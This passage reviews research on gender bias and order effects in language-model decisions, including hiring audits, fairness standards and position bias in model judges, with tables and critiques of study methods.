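The comparison between closed and open models is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues report that closed models had distinct "preferences" for masculine people in the dilemmas about harm, but being chosen in those dilemmas means being thrown out or run over. The preprint, Yan, Zhu and Xu (2025), also defines the score behind this comparison in two opposite ways. In the method section, a positive value means a stronger preference among open models, but in a figure caption it means a stronger preference among closed models. The conclusion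 that closed models favour mainstream groups therefore needs checking against the original data.

### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Whether a preference for women is unfair depends partly on the standard of fairness, and Rozado describes two. Individual fairness requires a decision-maker to treat people with the same relevant qualities alike, whatever their gender or ethnicity. Group fairness concerns how outcomes are distributed between groups, and may allow or require treating people differently to correct an existing disadvantage.

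The two standards can conflict when groups differ in the quality that matters for the decision. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, compared with 40 of 100 in another. A lender uses the same rule for everyone, approving 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. It approves 56 people from the first group and 44 from the second. Approving 50 from each would equalise the outcomes, but the lender would have to apply a stricter rule to the first group than to the second.

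Measures of group fairness can also conflict. In this example the lender makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but 86% of the approved borrowers in the first group repay, compared with 73% in the second. Rozado notes that when groups differ in this way, no imperfect method can equalise both the rate of wrongful approvals and the reliability of approvals.

In Rozado's experiment, equal treatment and equal outcomes mostly don't conflict, because every document appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's. A model that treated individuals alike would have chosen men and women equally often. Choosing women for 56.4% of good outcomes therefore fails both the test of equal treatment and the simplest test of equal outcomes.

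The standards differ more when results are near parity. A model that chooses women for 48.7% of layoffs has almost no problem under the equal-outcomes standard. That average isn't enough for equal treatment, because anyone who would have kept their job under another name has a complaint, even if equal numbers of men and women are affected. The same applies to Qwen3-Max, which chose the woman's proposal only 52.6% of the time but changed 5.6% of its decisions when the genders were swapped.

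A supporter of group fairness could reply that matched documents leave out the inequality that most needs correcting. If women in some field have had fewer opportunities, their real files may look weaker, and a model that treats all files alike would pass that disadvantage on. A preference for women might then narrow the gap in outcomes. But the same preference would widen the gap in fields where women already receive most of the good outcomes, so the argument would not justify it everywhere.

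Levy and colleagues adopt equal treatment as their moral standpoint and acknowledge that not all cultures share it. European Union law contains elements of both standards. Havinga cites a 2011 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices when accurate statistics supported the difference. The directive behind that case also permits "positive action" to compensate for disadvantages linked to sex. Governments and organisations adopt such measures deliberately, but Havinga found no developer that described its model's preference for women as one.

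## Why hiring audits disagree about which gender is favoured

All 22 models in Rozado's CV experiment favoured women, but other hiring audits have found models that favour men. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) reports that most of its six models tended to choose men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that GPT-3.5 favoured men, while nearly all later models favoured women or neither gender.

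The disagreement could come from the models (their generation, post-training or size) or from the task (whether the model sees a CV and how it has to answer). Researchers have tested the effect of post-training directly by comparing models' hiring decisions before and after it. They have also tested answer format directly, but the most thorough test did not involve hiring. The evidence on model size and missing CVs comes mainly from comparing models or studies that also differ in other ways.

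### Choosing between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X"

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal. For each one, they told the model that Mr. X and Ms. X had the same skills and background, and asked which it would call for an interview. They gave the model no CVs. The main prompt named Mr. X first, and a second version named Ms. X first. The last column is the average of the two published rates.

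| Model | Chose Ms. X when listed second | Chose Ms. X when listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

Three of the six models chose Ms. X more often even when Mr. X was listed first, so the abstract's statement that most models tend to favour men doesn't match the results. When the two orders are averaged, two models favour men, three favour women and Ministral favours neither. Ministral almost always chose whoever was listed first. When Mr. X was first, it tended to choose Ms. X only if the advertisement asked for a woman.

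The evidence that models disadvantage women is stronger for pay. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cut-off so that it recommended women for half of the jobs, and compared the advertised wages. Five of the six models recommended women for lower-paid jobs. The gap was about 9% for Llama 3.1 and Granite, and more than 50% for Ministral. Gemma had the strongest overall preference for women, but the jobs it recommended them for paid about 48% less.

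### Judging one applicant at a time

Gao and colleagues based their design on field experiments in which researchers send employers matched fictitious applications. They used 6,007 entry-level job postings from the United States and wrote candidate profiles with education and work history. The male and female versions of a profile had different names. Each prompt contained one posting and one profile, so there was no candidate order to balance. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

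Each model judged 48,048 pairs of profiles at temperature 0. The last column is derived from the published counts.

| Model | "Yes" overall | Women's "yes" rate minus men's (points) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | −1.92 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | −0.11 | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | +0.03 | 7.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | +0.18 | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | +0.41 | 3.8% |
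| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | +0.53 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | +0.63 | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | +0.67 | 5.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45% | +0.68 | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | +0.84 | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | +1.85 | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 46% | +2.12 | 10.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | +5.80 | 10.5% |

Only GPT-3.5 significantly favoured men. The gaps for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could easily be due to chance, and Gemma's gap is not significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

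A general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" affects men and women alike, so it can't create a gender gap, but it can make one look smaller. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80, but GPT-3.5 answered "yes" for 91% of the profiles, which left little room for a difference. On the log-odds scale, the two preferences are much closer in strength, at about 0.24 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for Claude 3 Haiku.

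Gemini 2.5 Flash gave different answers to the man and the woman in 7.8% of pairs, even though its overall gender gap was almost zero. Gender probably explains few of those differences. When Gao and colleagues compared Black and white applicants of the same gender, Gemini's answers differed in 8.1% of pairs, so any change of name seems to alter some close decisions.

### Model generation and post-training

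Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced the discrimination in their training text, that post-training then pushed models towards women and Black applicants, and that better methods have since brought them closer to neutral. Results for later models fit the last part of this explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much smaller gap than Claude 3 Haiku, and the four models from 2026 were all within 0.7 points of parity.

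The first part depends on GPT-3.5 alone, because the study included no other model from 2023. GPT-3.5 also favoured white applicants. Gao and colleagues cite a correlation between the race and gender gaps as evidence of a common cause, but the correlation calculated from their published figures falls from 0.31 across the 13 models to −0.07 without GPT-3.5.

Other studies have found the opposite preference in GPT-3.5. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave ten models 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. They removed the names and made three versions of each résumé, one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with no gender line. Each model scored each version from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 scored the female versions 0.29 points higher than the male ones on average, and its preference for women was significant in all three industries. *JobFair*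 also cites three earlier audits of GPT-3.5. One found a preference for men's names, one found a bias against men, and one found no detectable gender bias.

The *JobFair* experiment used a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, whereas Gao and colleagues give May 2023 as their model's release date, so an update may have changed the model's behaviour. The answer format could also explain the difference, since one study asked for scores and the other for a "yes" or "no". Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, still preferred Mr. X, so not all models stopped favouring men after 2023.

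*Hire Me or Not?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had different gender stereotypes about occupations, while GPT-4o-mini favoured women. The paper suggested that post-training might be adding new biases, but it didn't compare models before and after post-training, and successive releases also differ in other ways.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on generated applicant profiles for 177 occupations and compared ten post-trained models with their base versions. Every post-trained model in the study favoured women. In the matched pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%. The published figures imply that the base models selected women about 3% more often than equally qualified men, and the post-trained versions about 13% more often. Human employers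 in earlier field experiments favoured women by about 4%.

Post-training may have mainly amplified an existing preference for women, as it may have done with Llama 3.1's yes-no bias. It also made the models respond more strongly to everything else in the profile. The weights on qualifications rose by 235% to 352%, and relative to those weights, the gender effect grew by only about 10% to 50%.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through each stage of post-training. They asked it to write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying a gender, and used another model to classify the gender of each main character. The table shows how the odds of a female character changed. The last column applies those changes to a hypothetical occupation for which the base model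 writes about a woman half the time.

| Stage | Odds relative to the base model | Share of female characters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 50% |
| Tuning on example answers | 2.31 | 70% |
| Tuning on preferences | 2.77 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 76% |

Most of the change occurred at the first stage. The prompt may explain some of that, because the base model had to continue an unfinished text while the later versions received an instruction. But the three later versions had the same prompt, and the odds still rose by 36% between the first and the last of them. The example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too small a difference to explain the shift.

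Although writing about a woman isn't the same as preferring to hire one, a model that becomes more likely to mention women might also name them more often when it has to choose between two people. This is one possible explanation for Rozado's results outside hiring.

Post-training is therefore a good explanation for why many current models favour women more strongly than their base versions do. It doesn't explain why the audits disagree, because all six models that chose between Mr. X and Ms. X had been post-trained.

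### Model size

The six models in that experiment all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, but their average rates of choosing the woman ranged from 18% to 93%, so model size can't explain the variation. Size doesn't explain the results of Gao and colleagues either, since Qwen3.5 397B and Llama 3.1 8B had similar gaps though one is about fifty times larger.

The cleanest comparison is between the two Llama 3 models in *JobFair*, which belong to the same generation. Wang and colleagues ranked the male, female and neutral versions of each résumé by score, so that 1 was the best rank and 3 the worst. They then subtracted the female version's average rank from the male version's:

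| Model | Healthcare | Finance | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.105 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.335 | 0.360 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.090 | 0.155 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.390 | 0.315 | −0.025 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.050 |

The two Llama models had similarly small gaps. Google's and Anthropic's cheaper models favoured women more than their more expensive models did in healthcare and finance, but not in construction. Neither company publishes its models' sizes, and the models may also differ in how they were trained.

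Other studies have also found that larger models are not reliably fairer. Rozado found that bias did not decrease with size, and the models that favoured women in the study by Wang, Shen and Thaler ranged from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added job-irrelevant social and cultural details to anonymised résumés and found that neither a model's family nor its size made its decisions robust.

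### A CV or only a job advertisement

Economists distinguish two reasons why an employer might discriminate. In statistical discrimination, an employer who knows little about an applicant uses gender to guess how productive they will be, so the bias should fade as the employer learns more. In taste-based discrimination, the employer simply prefers one group, so further information makes no difference. A model given only the titles of Mr. X and Ms. X has more reason to rely on gender than one given two detailed CVs.

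The *JobFair* experiment tested this by cutting each résumé to about 10%, 40% and 60% of its content. Wang and colleagues then fitted an equation to the gap in ranks:

gap = α + β × log(number of words)

A positive gap means the model favours women. If β is zero, the length of the résumé doesn't affect the gap. If β is negative, a preference for women weakens as the résumé gets longer. For Claude 3 Sonnet, α was 0.553 and β was −0.066. With natural logarithms, the gap is 0.25 for a résumé of 100 words and 0.10 for one of 1,000 words.

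Wang and colleagues found a significant β in only two of the ten models and concluded that the bias in the other eight was taste-based. That conclusion is too strong, because they required a p-value below 0.0005 to allow for the number of tests, which makes it easy to miss a real effect. Six models had a p-value below 0.05. With more information, the gap shrank in three of those six and grew in the other three, so the theory that bias fades with information doesn't describe these models well either.

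Wang and colleagues also treat α as the taste-based part of the bias, which should be the gap that remains when the model has the full résumé. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, so α is the predicted gap for a résumé of one word. For Llama 3 8B, α was −0.165. Wang and colleagues read this as a taste-based bias against women, although the model ranked women slightly higher in all three industries when given the full résumés.

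Wang, Shen and Thaler tested the effect of missing information by leaving work experience out of some profiles. This reduced the advantage for women, but only in post-trained models. The reduction might help to explain why some models favour men when given no CV at all.

The results for individual models don't support a simple rule. Llama 3.1 8B chose Mr. X more often when it was given only a job advertisement, but slightly favoured women when Gao and colleagues gave it a profile. Llama 3 8B chose Ms. X 86% of the time with no CV, although the *JobFair* equation predicts that its preference for women should almost disappear at 100 words.

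A missing CV may explain how large the effects are better than it explains which gender they favour. If two candidates are otherwise identical, their gender and the order they are listed in can decide almost every choice. The gaps were only a few points when the models had a profile to read.

The jobs also differ between the audits. Hoffstedde and colleagues suggest that the direction of the bias may depend on gendered language in job descriptions. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's audit, Llama 3.1 chose women for 31% of the Indian jobs in construction and 50% of those in personal care. They report no higher rate for the model in any occupational group, so a different mix of jobs would probably not have made it favour women.

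Some audits don't measure the effect of a stated gender. GPT-4o had one of the strongest preferences for women in *JobFair*, but *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) found that it gave men and women similar scores. That study used real applicants' résumés with the personal information masked, so it didn't test how GPT-4o would have scored the applicants if it had known their gender.

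### Answer format

The audits also used different answer formats. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi made the model choose one of two people, Gao and colleagues asked for a "yes" or "no" about one person, and in *JobFair* the model had to give a score.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how much this matters by putting the same questions to three small models in several formats. They took 360 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. In one example, a girl finds her mathematics class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing it. The models had to say who was bad at mathematics, in three ways:

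- **Multiple choice:** they chose between the boy, the girl and "undetermined", with the options in all six possible orders.
- **Rating scale:** they rated their agreement with a statement such as "The boy is bad at math", on scales of 2 to 10 points.
- **Free text:** they answered in their own words, and a fourth model sorted the replies into the original three options.

Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" in the first format, strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at mathematics in the second, and answered "The boy" in the third. Each model answered every version ten times. Merzlyakova and colleagues scored the answers from −100% (always against the stereotype) to +100% (always in line with it).

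Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. A developer could therefore pick a different model as the fairest depending on the format. The change in ranking was larger than the effect of reordering the options or asking for an explanation.

The formats seem to hide bias in different ways. In free text, the models more often named no one, which lowers the score but doesn't show that the stereotype has gone. On the rating scales, they often gave extreme answers in both directions, which cancelled out when averaged. For questions without enough information to answer, a model could average near zero while still agreeing strongly with many stereotypes.

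A second test used 158 survey questions about gender and compared the models' answers with those of the American public. The ranking again reversed. Mistral's answers were closest to public opinion in multiple choice and free text, but furthest from it on the rating scales.

This is direct evidence that format can change which model looks most biased, but it doesn't show that format can turn a preference for women into a preference for men. BBQ measures agreement with stereotypes, and none of the questions asked a model to make a hiring decision. The formats also changed the task, because a model can agree with statements about both the boy and the girl, but when asked to choose between them it can pick only one. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge this and note that larger models may react differently.

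Hiring tests that compare formats show that format affects the size of a bias, but the format that makes it larger varies between studies. The models Rozado tested favoured women more clearly when they compared two CVs than when they rated each one alone. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, 18 models came closer to the ideal result in direct comparisons than when they scored résumés to make a shortlist. However, the ideal shortlist was harder to achieve. It required all 41 résumés for a job to tie for the top score, so even a tiny difference in scores would count as a failure, whereas in a direct comparison the altered résumé only had to win half the time.

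Which gender a model favours can depend on what it is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. Audits of job offers and salaries could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The personality that a prompt assigns to a model can also reverse its preference. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that Llama 3.1 8B chose the woman 41% of the time when the prompt described no personality. It chose her 95% of the time when the prompt described an open and imaginative person. When the prompt described a selfish and distrustful person, the model refused to choose in 64% of cases and picked the woman in only 11% of the rest. The model and the job advertisements stayed the same, so model generation and size cannot explain the change.

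Llama 3.1 8B favoured men in one audit and women in another, so it would be a good model for testing the remaining explanations. An experimenter could give it the same jobs with and without CVs, and ask each time for a choice, a "yes" or "no", and a rating. Nobody appears to have done this, so it is still unclear whether the CV, the answer format or some other difference between the audits caused the reversal.

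## Order effects when models compare two people, texts or objects

In several hiring audits, an applicant's place in the prompt mattered more than their gender. The models Rozado tested, for instance, chose the first-listed CV in 63.5% of cases. But a model that favours the first option in one task may favour the second in another, and which one it favours can also depend on how good the options are and how the prompt is laid out.

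### Good options and poor options

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between two résumés or between two colours for a child's room. GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés for four professions at four levels of quality. Each model suggested its own colours, from ideal ones such as sky blue to harsh ones such as black. At each level, Yin and colleagues picked two options, neither of which consistently beat the other, and presented them in both orders. The two résumés in a pair always had names of the same gender.

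The table gives the share of choices that went to the first option at temperature 1. Yin and colleagues later repeated the colour test with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Task and model | Highest quality | Second level | Third level | Lowest quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
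| Colours, GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Colours, Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Colours, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Colours, Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

In every row, the model favoured the first option when both were excellent and the second when both were poor. The résumé prompt called the applicants "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2", so the labels may have contributed to that result, but the colour prompt had no labels.

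The published p-values, some as small as 10⁻⁵⁸, overstate the evidence, because the 192 answers at each résumé level come from only four pairs of résumés, one per profession. The colour test used only one pair per level. The pattern is credible mainly because it recurs across two very different tasks and four models. It is much less certain at which level the preference switches. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku already favoured the second of two "good" résumés, while Llama 3 8B still strongly favoured the first.

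Yin and colleagues conjecture that a model compares each option with a standard learned from its training text, and exaggerates how far the option is above or below it. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini, when given three résumés, chose the middle one 82% to 92% of the time at the three lower levels. A simpler conjecture is that a model takes the first option if it is good enough and otherwise moves on to the next. That would fit GPT-4o-mini's choices, but the other two models usually chose the last of three weak résumés.

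### When order overrides a weak preference

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that order effects usually occur when a model has no preference between the options, and that always picking "A" or always picking "B" is a learned way of expressing indifference. Choosing the first of two colours, for example, does little harm if the model has no preference between them. The paper found that order effects become rarer as models get larger and have firmer preferences, and that averaging a model's answers over both orders predicts its other choices better. The better predictions are weak evidence for indifference, because averaging would also help if order were an ordinary bias pushing against real preferences.

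Yin and colleagues tested whether order can override a preference. Suppose a model chooses option X with probability 0.95 when X comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. At temperature 0, the model always chooses whichever option comes first, so it seems to have no preference. At temperature 1, it chooses X 62.5% of the time, averaged over both orders. Yin and colleagues call such a preference fragile, and call a preference robust if the model chooses the same option in both orders even at temperature 0.

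Yin and colleagues tested each pair 600 times, half in each order. The models had a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of the twelve résumé comparisons, where they chose the preferred option 54% to 66% of the time. Order can therefore make a model choose an option it prefers slightly less. Yin and colleagues call this option "strictly inferior", but it is inferior only by the model's own preferences, which may not match the quality of the résumés.

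### Order, gender and individual names

In a further 1,024 comparisons per model, each pair had one man's name and one woman's. The second column below shows how often the model chose the position it had favoured at the same quality level when both names were of the same gender. The women's shares are averages of the published figures for the four quality levels. Both Cohen's h values use an even split as the baseline.

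| Model | Favoured position chosen | Woman chosen | h for order | h for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.8% | 56% | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 84.3% | 59% | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.5% | 61% | 0.82 | 0.22 |

For Llama, Yin and colleagues report an h of 0.46, which matches the rate of 72.3% in their main text. Their appendix gives a rate of 86.5%, which corresponds to an h of 0.82, and their results by quality level support this higher figure. The lower figure comes from counting the wrong position as the favoured one for "good" résumés. Using the higher figure strengthens their conclusion that order mattered more than gender.

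The one exception was with the best résumés, where Claude 3 Haiku chose the first applicant only 55% of the time but the woman 71% of the time.

The comparison also understates the effect of gender, because a strong order effect masks it. With weak résumés, GPT-4o-mini chose the second applicant every time, so men and women each won exactly half. With "good" résumés, the second applicant still usually won, but gender clearly mattered. Women won 41% of the time when listed first and 94% when listed second, while men won 6% and 59%.

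Some models also preferred particular names. Yin and colleagues used 30 common American names, chosen to avoid differences in race or ethnicity, and had the models choose among three applicants of the same gender. If names made no difference, each would be chosen about 32 times. GPT-4o-mini's totals ranged from 26 to 38, but Claude 3 Haiku's ranged from 8 for Nicole Harris to 62 for Christopher Taylor. In direct comparisons, Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 trials.

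Surnames may be part of the reason. One man and one woman shared each surname. The two people called Harris had Claude's lowest totals, while the two called Clark were both in its top five. The gender comparison used only four men's and four women's names, including Christopher Taylor and Andrew Harris, so name preferences may have affected its results. Yin and colleagues did not separate the effect of names from the effect of gender.

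### Why order mattered less for bad outcomes

In Rozado's scenarios outside hiring, models chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time for good outcomes such as promotions, but order had little or no effect for bad outcomes such as layoffs. The dependence on quality might explain this difference, though this is an inference that neither study tested.

The good outcomes fit well because both people probably looked strong. Models wrote the application letters and reports, and models tend to write flattering ones.

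The pattern fits bad outcomes less well, because Rozado found almost no order effect when models chose which employee to lay off. If both employees look poor, a model that follows the pattern should prefer the second and therefore lay off the first. If the model instead compares how strong the case for each layoff is, two strong cases should also lead it to choose the first.

Order effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out. With Yin and colleagues' "good" résumés, two models strongly favoured the second applicant and one strongly favoured the first. Or one person in each unfavourable scenario may have had a plainly worse record. Rozado's released answers could show which explanation is right. Reversing the order should rarely have changed the choice if the records were clearly unequal, but should often have changed it if effects cancelled out, in different directions for different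 models or scenarios.

### Models that judge summaries

Developers often use a model to judge other models' writing. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the first comparisons, so the researchers held every summary to about 10% of its article's length, after which the longer one won 57%.

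Each judge then compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, and did this twice, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them. The swap-flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge chose the same slot in both orders. The last column counts all disagreements between the two orders when the judge could also answer "Equal".

| Judge | Article's place | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Swap-flip rate | Disagreement with "Equal" allowed |
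|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52% | 1% | 53% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7% | 26% | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 11% | 17% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10% | 36% | 46% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15% | 12% | 27% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8% | 40% | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19% | 6% | 25% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11% | 12% | 24% | 31% |

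The swap-flip rate mixes bias with random inconsistency. A judge that flipped a coin would have a rate of 50%, even though it would choose the first and second slots equally often. The bias b is the share for the first slot minus the share for the second. For DeepSeek-V3.1, b is +0.51 with the article first and −0.18 with the article last.

Moving the article can reverse the effect, as it did for DeepSeek. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary printed next to the article, although the difference was only one point for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last. Yin and colleagues kept the layout of each task fixed, so the quality pattern may not hold for other layouts.

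When swapping the order changed the judge's choice, the two summaries were barely more similar to each other than in pairs where the choice stayed the same. Zarei and colleagues suggest that all the summaries were close in quality and that the judge chose by position when little else distinguished them.

Some models favor one position much more strongly than others do. On SummEval, a standard set of machine-written summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 794 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever text came second in both orders, and one in which it chose whichever came first. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

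### What allowing "Equal" changed

Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" to the ordinary prompt, which let the judge call two summaries tied. Complete reversals became less common in seven of the eight settings, but total disagreement rose in six because the judge sometimes named a winner in one order and answered "Equal" in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals fell from 27% of pairs to 13%, but in another 26% the judge named a winner in only one order.

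DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "Equal", but mentioning that option made it choose the first slot more often. When the article came first, the model's disagreement rate rose from 53% to 70%.

The "Equal" option worked better when combined with reflection, in which the judge wrote an analysis of each summary separately before comparing the two on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The combination reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the four criteria without reflection or "Equal". But judging by criteria had itself increased disagreement in most settings, so the improvement over the ordinary prompt was smaller. For GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement was higher with the full procedure (36%) than with the ordinary forced choice (28%).

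However, the "Equal" option led to many ties. The judges answered "Equal" in both orders in 51% to 67% of the comparisons, and consistently named a winner in only 9% to 29%. With reflection but no "Equal" option, they named a consistent winner in 37% to 73%. Ties may be the right answer for summaries this similar, but a developer who has to pick one system learns less from them. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so they couldn't check whether the more consistent verdicts were also more accurate.

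### How order can hide a real preference

Presenting each pair in both orders keeps an order effect from creating a false preference, but the effect can still make a real preference look weaker. If the judge picks the same slot both times, each option wins once, so the pair adds an even split to the total. Write s for the share of pairs decided by order and c for how often an option wins among the rest:

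measured share = (1 − s) × c + s × ½

Suppose a model prefers one kind of text in 90% of the pairs that it decides by content:

| Pairs decided by order | Measured preference |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 40% | 74% |
| 80% | 58% |

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found order effects in data from an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models had chosen between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films, and usually preferred the model-written ones. In the 27 runs for which the rate was recorded, the model chose the first text between 11% of the time (GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's film summaries) and 92% of the time (Llama 3.1 70B judging Mixtral's product descriptions). Order decided the choice for 8% to 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%.

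In one case, the order effect looked like a bias against the model's own writing. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones in 63% of trials, while the other models chose Llama's descriptions in about 83%. But order decided 72% of the items for Llama and only 26% for the others. Solving the formula for c, the preference rate on the remaining items, gives about 96% for Llama and 94% for the others, so there is no sign that Llama favored its own text less than the other models did.

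Looking only at the items decided by content has a drawback too. The model's preferences are strongest on those items, so c probably overstates its average preference. The true average is likely between the two figures. The order effect therefore can't have produced the preference for model-written text in the original finding, and may have made it look smaller than it is.

### Causes of order effects

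A language model reads from left to right, so it processes the first option without any information about the second. This may favour early items. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a small left-to-right model trained to recall lists tended to start from the beginning and remembered the first items best. A model designed to read the whole list in both directions had no such preference. However, recalling a list is a different task from choosing between two applicants, and this explanation can't account for why models sometimes favour the second option.

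Models can favour early options because of their position rather than their labels. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models long lists of numbered answers, then reversed the numbers without moving the answers. The models still favoured the early positions, and this preference got stronger as the lists grew.

Larger models often have smaller order effects. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker order effect, and GPT-4o had almost none. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested size more broadly with multiple-choice questions. They moved the right answer from A to D and measured the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions:

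| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues' results on model size are mixed, although they conclude that increasing it greatly reduces the bias. The smallest model showed the most bias, but when the Qwen models answered directly, the gap was larger in the 235-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter one. Reasoning helped more reliably, and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length before answering had a smaller gap than the ordinary version.

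The five examples made some models more biased, perhaps because the right answers in the examples were unevenly spread over the four letters. The bias also varied by language. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

Each option's letter changed with its position, so the gaps combine order and label effects. These questions also had right answers, so the results may not tell us much about choices between equally good options, where knowing the facts doesn't help a model choose.

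Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models to choose between two numbers, two first names or two invented city names. Each model compared 200 pairs of each kind in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, such as "Which of these two names would you champion?"

A model's order effect, even a strong one, can change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name 82% of the time and the first-listed number 63% of the time. But *BayesJudge* found that it favoured the second text when comparing summaries, and in Huang's yes-or-no questions it favoured the answer printed last. GPT-5 Mini was close to even on names (51%) and numbers (48%), but chose the first-listed city only 39% of the time.

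Wording also changed the order effect. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, commands such as "Please indicate which of these two names you lean towards" tended to favour the first option more. When the options were names or cities, questions with a phrase inserted in the middle tended to favour the second option. A wording that favoured the first-listed name usually favoured the first-listed city too, which suggests the differences between wordings aren't just noise. A developer who uses only one wording therefore can't rely on the average order effect across many wordings.

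### Remedies and their costs

Take the earlier example of a model that chooses applicant X over applicant Y with probability 0.95 when X comes first and 0.30 when X comes second. The model slightly prefers X. The table shows what four procedures would do with this pair:

| Procedure | Calls | X chosen | Y chosen | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
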